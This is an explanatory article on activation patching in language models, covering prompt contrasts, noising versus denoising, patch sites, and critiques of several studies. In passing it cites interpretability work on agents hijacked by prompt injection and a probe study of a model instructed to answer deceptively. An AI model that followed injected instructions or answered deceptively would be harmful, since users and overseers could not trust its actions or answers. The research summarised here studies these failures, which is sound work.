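# Activation patching and per-layer KL divergence: locating the layers where a language model computes a behaviour

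## What activation patching is and what a located layer means

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network a particular output depends on. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes before producing an output. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and replaces the corresponding activations with the saved ones during the run. If the output moves towards what the first input produced, the replaced activations contribute to the difference between the two outputs.

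With language models, researchers commonly repeat the patch at every layer and plot the change in output against the layer. They can measure the change in the model's predictions for one or two chosen words or for its whole vocabulary. One option for the whole vocabulary is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from a reference distribution. Plotting it for each layer gives a per-layer KL profile. Researchers use these curves to claim that a behaviour is located at, for example, layer 15 or in the middle third of the model. How much that claim means depends on how a language model is built and on what the patch replaced.

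### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model used in much of the early patching work, has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters.

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions by taking, at each token, a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer applies the same nonlinear transformation at every position separately.

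Both sublayers add their output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention sublayer has made its addition. (The equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each sublayer.) The running vector h at each token position is the residual stream. After layer 20 it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of forty sublayers. A later sublayer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative, but if none does, whatever layer 3 added is still there at layer 30. Much of the difficulty in interpreting layer-by-layer results comes from this persistence.

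To predict the next token, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position after the last layer by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers are the next-token distribution, which a KL profile compares between runs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) covers the steps from residual stream to distribution in detail.

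### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose correct completion is "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", whose correct completion is "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output.
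3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with its value from the clean run. That place might be the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the landmark's name. The model computes everything after it in the ordinary way.

We compare the patched run with the corrupted run. The patched run's prompt doesn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so if "Paris" becomes much more likely there, the information must have come in through the overwritten vector, and the rest of the model must have used it. Repeating the patched run once per layer gives the profile. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a profile at one token position takes 48 patched runs plus the other two runs.

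The donor is the run that supplies the saved activation. Here the donor is the clean run, and patching its activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. Researchers can also patch corrupted activations into the clean run to see how the output gets worse, which is called noising. Ferrando and colleagues express both with the do-operator from causal inference: f(x | do(f^c(x) = h̃)) is the model's output on prompt x when the activation of component c is set to h̃ instead of the value the model would have computed.

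Both prompts are in English, state a fact, and need a place name next. The parts of the model that process these shared features should have much the same activations in both runs, so swapping them has little effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) count this as the method's main advantage over deleting activations, because the researcher chooses which difference to trace and holds the rest fixed. For the same reason, a profile for this pair can't show how the model determines that a place name should come next.

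### Reading an activation and replacing it

Methods that only inspect activations take less work than patching, and two are widely used. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations at one layer. The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the model's unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, to show which tokens would score highest. Either method might show that "Paris" is recoverable from layer 20, but neither tests whether the model goes on to use that information.

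*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i+j, i+j+k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Patching the first unit with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6) changes it from 3 to 9, but the output stays at 6 because the unit's output weight is 0. Patching the middle unit from the same run changes the output to 15. A probe can recover i+j perfectly from the first unit for every possible input, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

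Even if nobody would train a network like that, a language model can easily carry unused information, because its residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers added. Barez and colleagues describe such leftover information as a standing problem for probes, and they call the logit lens correlational for the same reason.

There is also some evidence from a full-sized model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a published truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to split the activation at layer 20 into a sum of features that can be removed separately. They then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features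 appeared on both lists. Removing 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they repeated the experiment over five random seeds, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, 10.5% against 5.9%, so the probe-only features had some effect but were still a poor guide to what the model was using.

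Activation patching can support a causal claim because a language model can process the same prompt twice with only one vector changed. Any difference between the patched and corrupted outputs must come from that change. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they compare groups and have to consider how the groups differ. The causal claim from patching covers only one activation, one donor and one set of prompts.

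### Where the method came from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this style of analysis to language models. It borrowed a framework in which a treatment affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In the paper's medical example, a drug may give patients headaches that lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin is a mediator because it has its own effect on their health. The paper treated neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) as mediators.

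They studied gender bias in GPT-2. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To find how much of this shift passes through a given neuron, they ran the model on the nurse prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes on the "man" prompt. This is a patched run, and they called the resulting change the indirect effect. On a separate set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 matched the effect of patching all of them.

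Geiger and colleagues arrived at the same operation by asking whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by first computing x+y at some location and then adding z. Patching that location from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should then produce 4+5+3 = 12. This test is more demanding than checking whether the output changes, because the hypothesis predicts the exact output. The toy network with the useless first unit fails the test because it outputs 6. They called the operation an interchange intervention and applied it to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. A fine-tuned BERT model with 88% accuracy partly matched the hypothesised algorithm, but a network with 46% accuracy did not. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the formal theory and extends it to nested interventions and to variables spread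 over several parts of a network.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) made layer-by-layer results widely known. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They produced the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, rather than by using a second prompt. They then restored clean activations one at a time, and called the procedure causal tracing. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Strong effects also appeared, as expected, in the last layers at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about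 the subject, based on the effect at the subject's last token and further experiments on the MLP sublayers there. The conclusion has been influential and is still disputed, and a 2026 paper on the subject is titled *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*.

Several names refer to nearly the same operation. Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising as other names for activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda add resample ablation, which usually means the noising direction. They advise against "causal tracing" because some people use it for the version with random noise and others for denoising in general. Because usage varies, it helps to check where a paper's patched activations came from and which run received them.

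### Three claims about a layer

Suppose a study patches the residual stream at each layer and finds a large effect at layer 15. The study might then make any of at least three claims.

The weakest claim about layer 15 is that it carries the signal, meaning that its residual stream contains the information that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower, or that the answer is Paris. A good probe is enough to support this claim, which can be true even if the model never uses the information at that layer.

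Next, the study might claim that changing the activation at layer 15 changes the behaviour. Patching tests this directly. When a paper calls a layer "located" based on a patching profile alone, this is the sense of the word that the evidence supports.

Another possible claim is that layer 15 computes the signal, meaning that its attention or MLP sublayer takes in something like "Eiffel Tower" and adds something like "Paris" that was not there before. This is usually what people want to know, but patching the residual stream does not establish it. The clean vector at layer 15 includes everything that layers 1 to 14 added in the clean run. If layer 9 computed the signal and layers 10 to 15 added nothing relevant, the patch at layer 15 could work just as well. The last layer is the extreme case. The model computes its prediction only from the final residual stream at the last token, so patching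 that vector reproduces the clean output exactly, even if the last layer added nothing.

Experiments show the signal being passed along in this way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports patching OLMo-2-13B and two other models on prompts that require the model to repeat the subject of an earlier sentence. Patching changes the answer when applied at the subject's own token in early layers and at the final token of the prompt in late layers. Many of the layers that carry the signal would therefore change the answer if patched, but presumably few of them compute it.

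Papers often switch between these claims. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, describes layer-by-layer patching of the last token first as a way to localise computation and then, in the same sentence, as showing which band of layers carries each piece of it. Readers have to work out from the experiment which claim the evidence supports.

A component can also do necessary computation and show no effect when patched. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings "Prize" back. Restoring only the head's clean output does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing, even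 though the circuit cannot work without the head.

A single residual-stream profile therefore can't show whether a layer computes a signal or only carries it forward. To tell the two apart, one can patch the sublayers' outputs separately, compare neighbouring layers, or intervene on the weights instead of the activations. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on the weights because a component that looks important under activation patching may only be collecting or amplifying a signal from earlier in the model.

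## Choosing the pair of prompts and the direction of the patch

Activation patching traces only the difference between two runs, so what a layer-by-layer profile shows depends on the second prompt. Researchers have to choose this prompt before they choose a layer or a measure.

### What a contrast traces

Heimersheim and Nanda pair the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with several others. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, so patching between the two locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark and recall facts about it. Patching with the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language, but may miss factual recall completely, because the model may use the same components to recall the fact in both languages. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the ..." locates where the model determines which attribute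 of the Colosseum to retrieve. The per-layer profiles from these pairs could all peak at different layers without contradicting one another.

The same thing happens in indirect object identification, a task that researchers often use as a test case. The model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt this prompt, including these:

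| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes John, the first name | The value and position of the answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes John, still the second name | The value of the answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Mary … John | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on a repeated name |
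| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All the components involved |

Zhang and Nanda tested how much this choice matters in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three "name mover" attention heads that copy the answer to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when they changed only the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the two names at the start instead.

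Researchers can also use two contrasts to separate two steps of one behaviour. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to pick the right answer and give its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one set of corrupted prompts that swaps the correct option's symbol and another that swaps its content.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts between prompts for exploration, which help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the proposed mechanism is supposed to handle.

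### Replacing words or adding noise

All of these pairs replace some words with similar ones. Meng and colleagues instead used random noise, which needs no second prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found in 2023 that noise can give a very different profile.

One comparison of noise and token replacement used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. With both methods, clean MLP activations were restored at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. When different numbers of layers were restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

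Some of this gap could come from how much information each method removes. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" still leaves the model with a famous landmark, whereas heavy noise may remove even the information that the subject is a landmark. Restoring the middle layers would then bring back more information under noise, so the peak would be higher even if both methods worked perfectly.

There is also evidence that noise stops the model from working normally. On clean indirect-object prompts, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the two names' roles swapped. Under noise, the heads put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

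Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers do. They measured the logit difference (the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's), scaled so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. The score was 1.04 under token replacement and only 0.49 under noise. The restored activations were equally clean in both experiments, but under noise other damaged activations probably still reached the name movers.

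Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the layer-16 peak isn't real, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend token replacement wherever possible and noise where no suitable substitute word exists. The noise also has to be strong enough to disrupt the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that at a level slightly below the one Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little for the patch to restore.

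Token replacement works even when the model can't produce the right answer, provided that the measure compares whole distributions. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of a model with several parallel residual streams, used replacement with KL divergence because only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed its check for factual recall, too few for a score based on correct answers.

### Prompts of different lengths

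A patch normally copies the vector at one position into the same position of the other run. If one landmark's name takes two more tokens than the other's, position 6 might hold the end of the name in one prompt and the word "is" in the other. The effect of the patch would then depend on this misalignment as well as on which landmark each prompt names.

The simplest solution is to use pairs with the same number of tokens. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, built 100 such pairs to study how Qwen-2.5-7B chooses between a weather tool and a calculator. One pair was "Show me the weather in Reykjavik now." and "Could you compute 24 plus 76?". They patched the residual stream at the final token, part of an ending that all the prompts share. Patching had little effect up to layer 14, but by layer 18 it changed the chosen tool in every pair.

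Prompt pairs have to be matched again for each model, because models split words into tokens differently. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, checks separately for each model which pairs suit single-token patching. It also patches all the tokens of the critical word together.

For prompts that vary more, researchers can match positions by their role. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. It adds up the effects within each span before averaging over prompts.

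Ignoring token position altogether is risky because a component that helps at one token and hurts at another can have a total effect near zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections between components in GPT-2 small by importance, once letting effects at different positions cancel and once preventing this. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data.

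Another option is to hold the response fixed and count positions within it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this for prompts of unequal length. Patching two chosen groups of tokens together gave a KL recovery of 16.2% in a Gemma model and 19.3% in a DeepSeek one. Many studies avoid the problem by patching only the last token of the prompt, which always has a counterpart. A profile made this way shows what a layer does at earlier tokens only after the result reaches the last token.

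### Denoising and noising

After choosing a pair of prompts, the researcher has to decide which run receives the patch. Denoising patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, and noising does the reverse. The choice matters because the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to explain why. Components A and B feed into component C, the only one connected to the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

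First let C be an AND gate, so that C is 1 only when A and B are both 1. Denoising A alone sets it to 1 in the corrupted run, but B is still 0, so C stays at 0. Denoising B alone fails for the same reason. Only denoising C restores the output. Noising A sets it to 0 in the clean run, which turns C off. Noising B or C also breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the whole circuit.

If C is instead an OR gate, it needs only one of its inputs. Denoising either A or B turns C on, so denoising finds all three components. Noising A or B alone does nothing because the other input is still 1 and keeps C on, so noising finds only C.

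The two directions differ because denoising tests a component when everything else starts out corrupted, while noising tests it when everything else starts out clean. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Real models can contain both structures. Components that work in series, such as a later attention head that depends on an earlier one, can behave like an AND gate. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups make up for about 0.7 of a lost contribution, so noising would show only about 0.3 of the original component's effect.

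Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately to a sum. They run both noising and denoising and compare the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary. Most of the circuit-finding methods they reviewed use noising alone and therefore tend to miss backup paths. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies the same analysis to study how circuits change during post-training.

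Some studies run both directions and then average them, which discards this information. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far each patch moves the output towards the donor's, as a fraction of the full gap, and reports the mean of the two directions. For the imaginary circuit, with an ADDER that weights its two inputs equally, patching A would give:

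| Gate | Denoising A | Noising A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is the same for all three gates, so it is better to plot the two profiles separately. When both show a large effect at the same layer, the evidence for that layer is stronger. Yu and colleagues found this at layer 20 in agents exposed to prompt injection, where text in outside data tries to give the agent new instructions. Patching the state from a hijacked run into runs that had resisted raised the attack's success rate to 65.4%, and the reverse patch lowered the rate in hijacked runs to 15.2%.

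### One donor or an average of many

Each patched run so far has copied the whole activation at a position from a single donor prompt, including the effects of differences between the prompts that the researcher didn't intend to study. Yu and colleagues tested how much this mattered in their tool-choice experiment. They used separate prompts to estimate a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes instructions from data, then patched only the part of the vector along that direction. At layers 18 to 22, this changed the chosen tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while patching everything except that part changed it in 4% to 7%.

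Patching from a second donor prompt can also show what information the patch carries. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies prompts whose examples follow a rule. It patches once from a matched prompt and once from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. Any effect that remains when the tokens differ must come from something more general than the tokens themselves, such as the rule.

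Averaging activations over many donor runs removes most of what is specific to each prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses this approach to look for attention heads that represent a task. Its clean prompts list opposites, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small", and its corrupted prompts pair unrelated words, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small". For each head, the study averages the activation over clean runs and patches the average into a corrupted run. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) averages the states from runs in which a model resisted a prompt injection and patches the average into runs in which it complied.

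Averaging activations over the clean prompts makes sense when they share the behaviour of interest, as they do here. An average over many landmarks would be a poor source of activations for the Eiffel Tower prompt, because it would dilute the signal for "Paris".

An average may also be unlike any activation the model would produce by itself, and it removes variation that later layers may need. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges these problems but still uses averages to test its circuits, partly because they give more complete circuits than activation patching does.

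The choice of replacement can noticeably change a result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tests how well the known indirect-object circuit works when everything outside it has been replaced. The circuit scored lower when the replacements came from single runs than when they were averages, and averaging over more prompts raised the score. Papers should therefore report how many runs they averaged as well as which ones.

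### Patching between two models

The two runs can also come from two models given the same prompt, usually a base model and a further-trained version of it. The runs then differ only because of what the training changed. The models need the same architecture, and their activations have to mean roughly the same things, which is more plausible when one was trained from the other.

This contrast can cover many changes, so patching the full activation doesn't show which one mattered. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched only selected parts of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model. Patching one part expected to matter raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching along a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%.

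Patching the residual stream at every token also creates a hybrid in which one model's early layers feed the other's late layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests all four combinations of base and tuned halves. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing base late layers with tuned ones raised the logit of the tuned model's preferred token, relative to that of the base model's preferred token, by 0.76 when the early layers were base and by 2.44 when they were tuned. Most of the benefit of the tuned late layers therefore depended on tuned early layers. For OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the corresponding gains on mathematics prompts were 3.43 and 3.28 logits, so its late layers worked just as well after untuned early layers.

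In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) patched the KV cache, which stores the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens, in both directions between base and fine-tuned versions of three models. For habits such as answering in German, the fine-tuned cache was usually enough to produce the behaviour in the base model, and the fine-tuned model usually lost it when given the base model's cache. Skills such as extracting data into a structured format mostly depended on the fine-tuned weights. In one Llama model, either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights could produce step-by-step reasoning, as in an OR gate. In some of the Qwen tests, harmful advice needed both, as in an AND gate.

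*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used patching between models to investigate where a model stores human preferences. Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, with those from its instruction-tuned version. The inputs were 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked one response in each pair as better. Chaudhury measured how the patch changed the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, not a KL profile.

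The score rose most for patches in the middle layers, while patches in early and late layers had little effect. Patching in random noise, or the base model's own activations, changed almost nothing. At layer 9, keeping only the four largest components of the tuned activations gave nearly the full effect. Chaudhury also fitted a sparse regression to predict the effect from how much the two models' activations differed at each layer, and only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient. Chaudhury concluded that preference alignment is located in a mid-layer bottleneck.

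The reverse patch is a problem for this conclusion, because putting base activations into the tuned model changed the score very little. Chaudhury interprets this as alignment information flowing in one direction. But if the middle layers were a bottleneck, replacing their activations with the base model's should have removed the preference. The result looks more like an OR gate, where the tuned middle-layer activations are sufficient to shift the base model but not necessary for the tuned model's preference.

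The weak effect in the late layers is also puzzling. If the patch replaced the whole residual stream at every token, patching the last layer would give the base model the tuned model's finished computation, and the score should nearly match the tuned model's. A higher peak in the middle would then mean that the hybrid overshot the tuned model. If the patch replaced less than the whole stream, the profile would need a different interpretation. The regression doesn't help much, because the coefficient at layer 8 is negative (−0.18), which, taken at face value, means that a larger difference between the models there predicts a smaller gain.

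It is also unclear how specific the result is to preferences. The paper describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but in places labels it as DPO, a method that trains directly on preferred and rejected responses. Instruction tuning changes many things besides preferences, and the patch transfers all of them. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model family and part of one dataset. It used a single pair of one-billion-parameter models and 80 examples, so it is a reason to look at the middle layers of other models but weak evidence about where those models store preferences.

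## Choosing which activations to overwrite

The weak late-layer effect in Chaudhury's study is hard to explain without knowing how much of each layer's state the patch replaced. With the same two prompts, the effect can stay flat across layers, rise, or have a single peak, depending on which activations the researcher overwrites.

After any layer, the residual stream of a ten-token prompt consists of ten vectors, one for each token. Depending on the question the experiment is meant to answer, a patch can overwrite all of them, only one, or only what a single sublayer or attention head adds to the stream.

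| Site of the patch | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer, every position | Does the patching code work? |
| Residual stream after one layer, one position | Does this token's vector carry the difference between the prompts in a form that later layers use? |
| Output of one attention or MLP sublayer | Does what this sublayer adds change the prediction? |
| Output of one attention head | Does what this head brings in from other tokens change the prediction? |
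| Sublayer outputs in a window of adjacent layers | Do these layers change the prediction when patched together? |
| Path from component A to component B | Does A affect the prediction through B? |

Papers also number layers differently. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a patch at layer 20 replaces that layer's input, while many other studies replace the output, so two profiles of the same model can differ by one layer for this reason alone. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes a less visible mismatch in GPT-NeoX-type models, where a common software option for saving the residual stream returns the last layer's state after the final normalisation. A researcher who writes that state back at the layer's output, before the normalisation, replaces an unnormalised state with a normalised one.

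### Every position at once

Write H_ℓ for the whole residual stream after layer ℓ, that is, the vectors at all n positions. Layer ℓ+1 computes H_(ℓ+1) from H_ℓ and its own fixed weights. It has no other access to the prompt, and neither does any later layer. If F_k is the function that layer k computes, and the model has L layers, the next-token distribution is

p = output(F_L(… F_(ℓ+2)(F_(ℓ+1)(H_ℓ)) …))

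In the corrupted run, information about the corrupted prompt reaches the later layers only through H_ℓ. If the researcher replaces H_ℓ with its clean value, the rest of the computation is the same as in the clean run, so the output is exactly the clean distribution and recovery is 100% on any measure. This is true for every ℓ, including ℓ = 0, where replacing all the embeddings has the same effect as typing in the clean prompt.

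The result would be the same whether a model computed the answer entirely in layer 3 or over 48 layers, so the profile doesn't show where the computation happens.

The derivation requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens and the later layers to belong to the model that supplied the activations, so it doesn't cover patching between a base and a tuned model. The patch also has to include everything that passes from one layer to the next. The model in *Ablate and Rescue* has several parallel residual streams, so overwriting only one leaves the others corrupted. The guarantee covers only the next token. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), the patches apply while the model reads the prompt but not while it writes its answer. With such a patch, the second and later tokens of the answer can still draw on the corrupted prompt, because the attention sublayers up to layer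 ℓ have stored states computed from it.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, an 18-layer transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from labelled example rows. In one dataset, each row held three random numbers, a, b and c, and the value to predict was a·b + c. Overwriting the full residual stream after any layer with its clean value recovered about 100% of the clean prediction. The researchers read this as consistent with a "highly distributed representation", in which every layer preserves enough information for a correct prediction.

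That reading depends on which positions they patched. Their equation for this patch, H̃_ℓ = H_ℓ^clean, has no position index, although their equations for finer patches do. The patch therefore replaced the whole table of activations, and the derivation guarantees the result. Every layer preserves enough information for the prediction, but that is true of any model built this way, including one that does the whole multiplication in a single layer. The flat profile is therefore not evidence for or against a distributed representation.

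The finer patches in the same study are more informative. Gupta and colleagues also overwrote the output of the attention between columns, one block of the table at a time. Overwriting the block for b, the number they had corrupted, recovered more than 100% in layers 0 to 4. The block for a recovered about 55%, and the block for c almost nothing. The block for the value to predict recovered close to nothing in early layers and about 100% at layer 17, the last one. So on this task, the relevant information is in particular blocks at particular layers. On a second task, the square of the sum of 50 columns, no single block recovered much at any layer. This suggests that the information is spread over many columns, but the corruption changed at least ten columns at once, so restoring one block could hardly have undone it in the early layers.

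In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by patching the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, because they consider patching it at all positions uninformative.

Other papers leave the token positions unclear. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) patched three small language models and reported that the effect of good news peaks 53–66% of the way through the layers, and that of bad news 14–27% of the way through. Its procedure specifies which layer to overwrite but not which token positions. The peaks could be real if the patch covered one position, but if it covered all of them, patching any layer should have the same effect, and rounding errors would determine where the peak appeared.

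### The last position

Patching only the last token gives a profile that can vary, but it must still reach 100% after the last layer, whatever the behaviour. The prediction depends only on h_L^n, the residual stream at the last position n after the last layer L:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L^n))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. Overwriting any other position after the last layer therefore has no effect.

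The starting point is often fixed too. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" both end in "in", so the embedding at the last position is the same for both prompts, and swapping it has no effect. Any behaviour that differs between such prompts will have a last-token profile that starts at 0 and ends at 1, so high recovery in the final few layers is not evidence that the model computes the behaviour late. Profiles for different behaviours can still differ in where they rise and how sharply.

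Jiang patched Mamba-130M, a 24-layer language model that has a residual stream but isn't a transformer, on two tasks, one about odd and even counts and one about nested brackets. The patches were made at the position where the model gives its answer. Patching after the last layer gave a recovery of 1.000 on both tasks. This value is guaranteed, and Jiang treats it as a check on the code. Patching after the second-to-last layer gave 0.975 on the counting task and 0.984 on the bracket task. Jiang calls these the informative values because the remaining layer could still mix in information from the corrupted tokens, but a high value is not very surprising with only one layer left.

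A sharp rise in recovery partway through a model is more informative. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, recovery at the last token rose from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20. Most of the information needed for the answer was missing from the last token before layer 20, so the next step was to look inside that layer.

### Following information between tokens

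Suppose a model has identified the Eiffel Tower at the token "Tower" by layer 5, and layer 20 copies this information to the last token. Patching the residual stream at "Tower" after any layer from 5 to 19 will restore "Paris". Patching it after layer 20 or later will fail, because the last token has already received the corrupted information. Patching the last token will work only from layer 20 onwards. Patching both tokens together would restore "Paris" from layer 5 onwards.

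Repeating the patch for every layer and every token gives a layer-by-position map. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes 480 patched runs. In this example, recovery would be high at the landmark until layer 20, and at the last token from then on.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives a real example, in which the clean and corrupted prompts differ by a swap of names. Patching the name tokens restored 0.93 of the effect at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, but only 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and nothing at layer 24. Patching the names, the descriptions and a set of marker tokens together restored at least 0.86 at every layer tested, so the signal was still present at layer 24. It had presumably moved to the markers, since patching the descriptions alone restored nothing at any layer. The combined profile is nearly flat, as we would expect from the derivation for all positions when a patch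 covers most of the tokens that matter.

A map like this suggests a route but doesn't prove it, because two tokens can show an effect at different depths without information having moved from one to the other. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) tested a route directly in two models that answer questions about bar charts. The corrupted charts had two legend entries swapped. Patching was most effective at the legend in early layers, at the words naming the data series in the question in middle layers, and at the final token in late layers.

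They then restored the clean legend states at an early layer and, in the same run, set the series words back to their corrupted values at a deeper layer. Recovery fell from 0.910 to 0.701 in InternVL3.5-8B and from 0.967 to 0.541 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Resetting the words naming the category, or the bars, instead lowered recovery by at most 0.035. Part of the legend's effect therefore passes through the series words. More than half of the recovery remained in both models, so the rest of the effect must have reached the answer through other tokens, or through the series words at layers before the reset.

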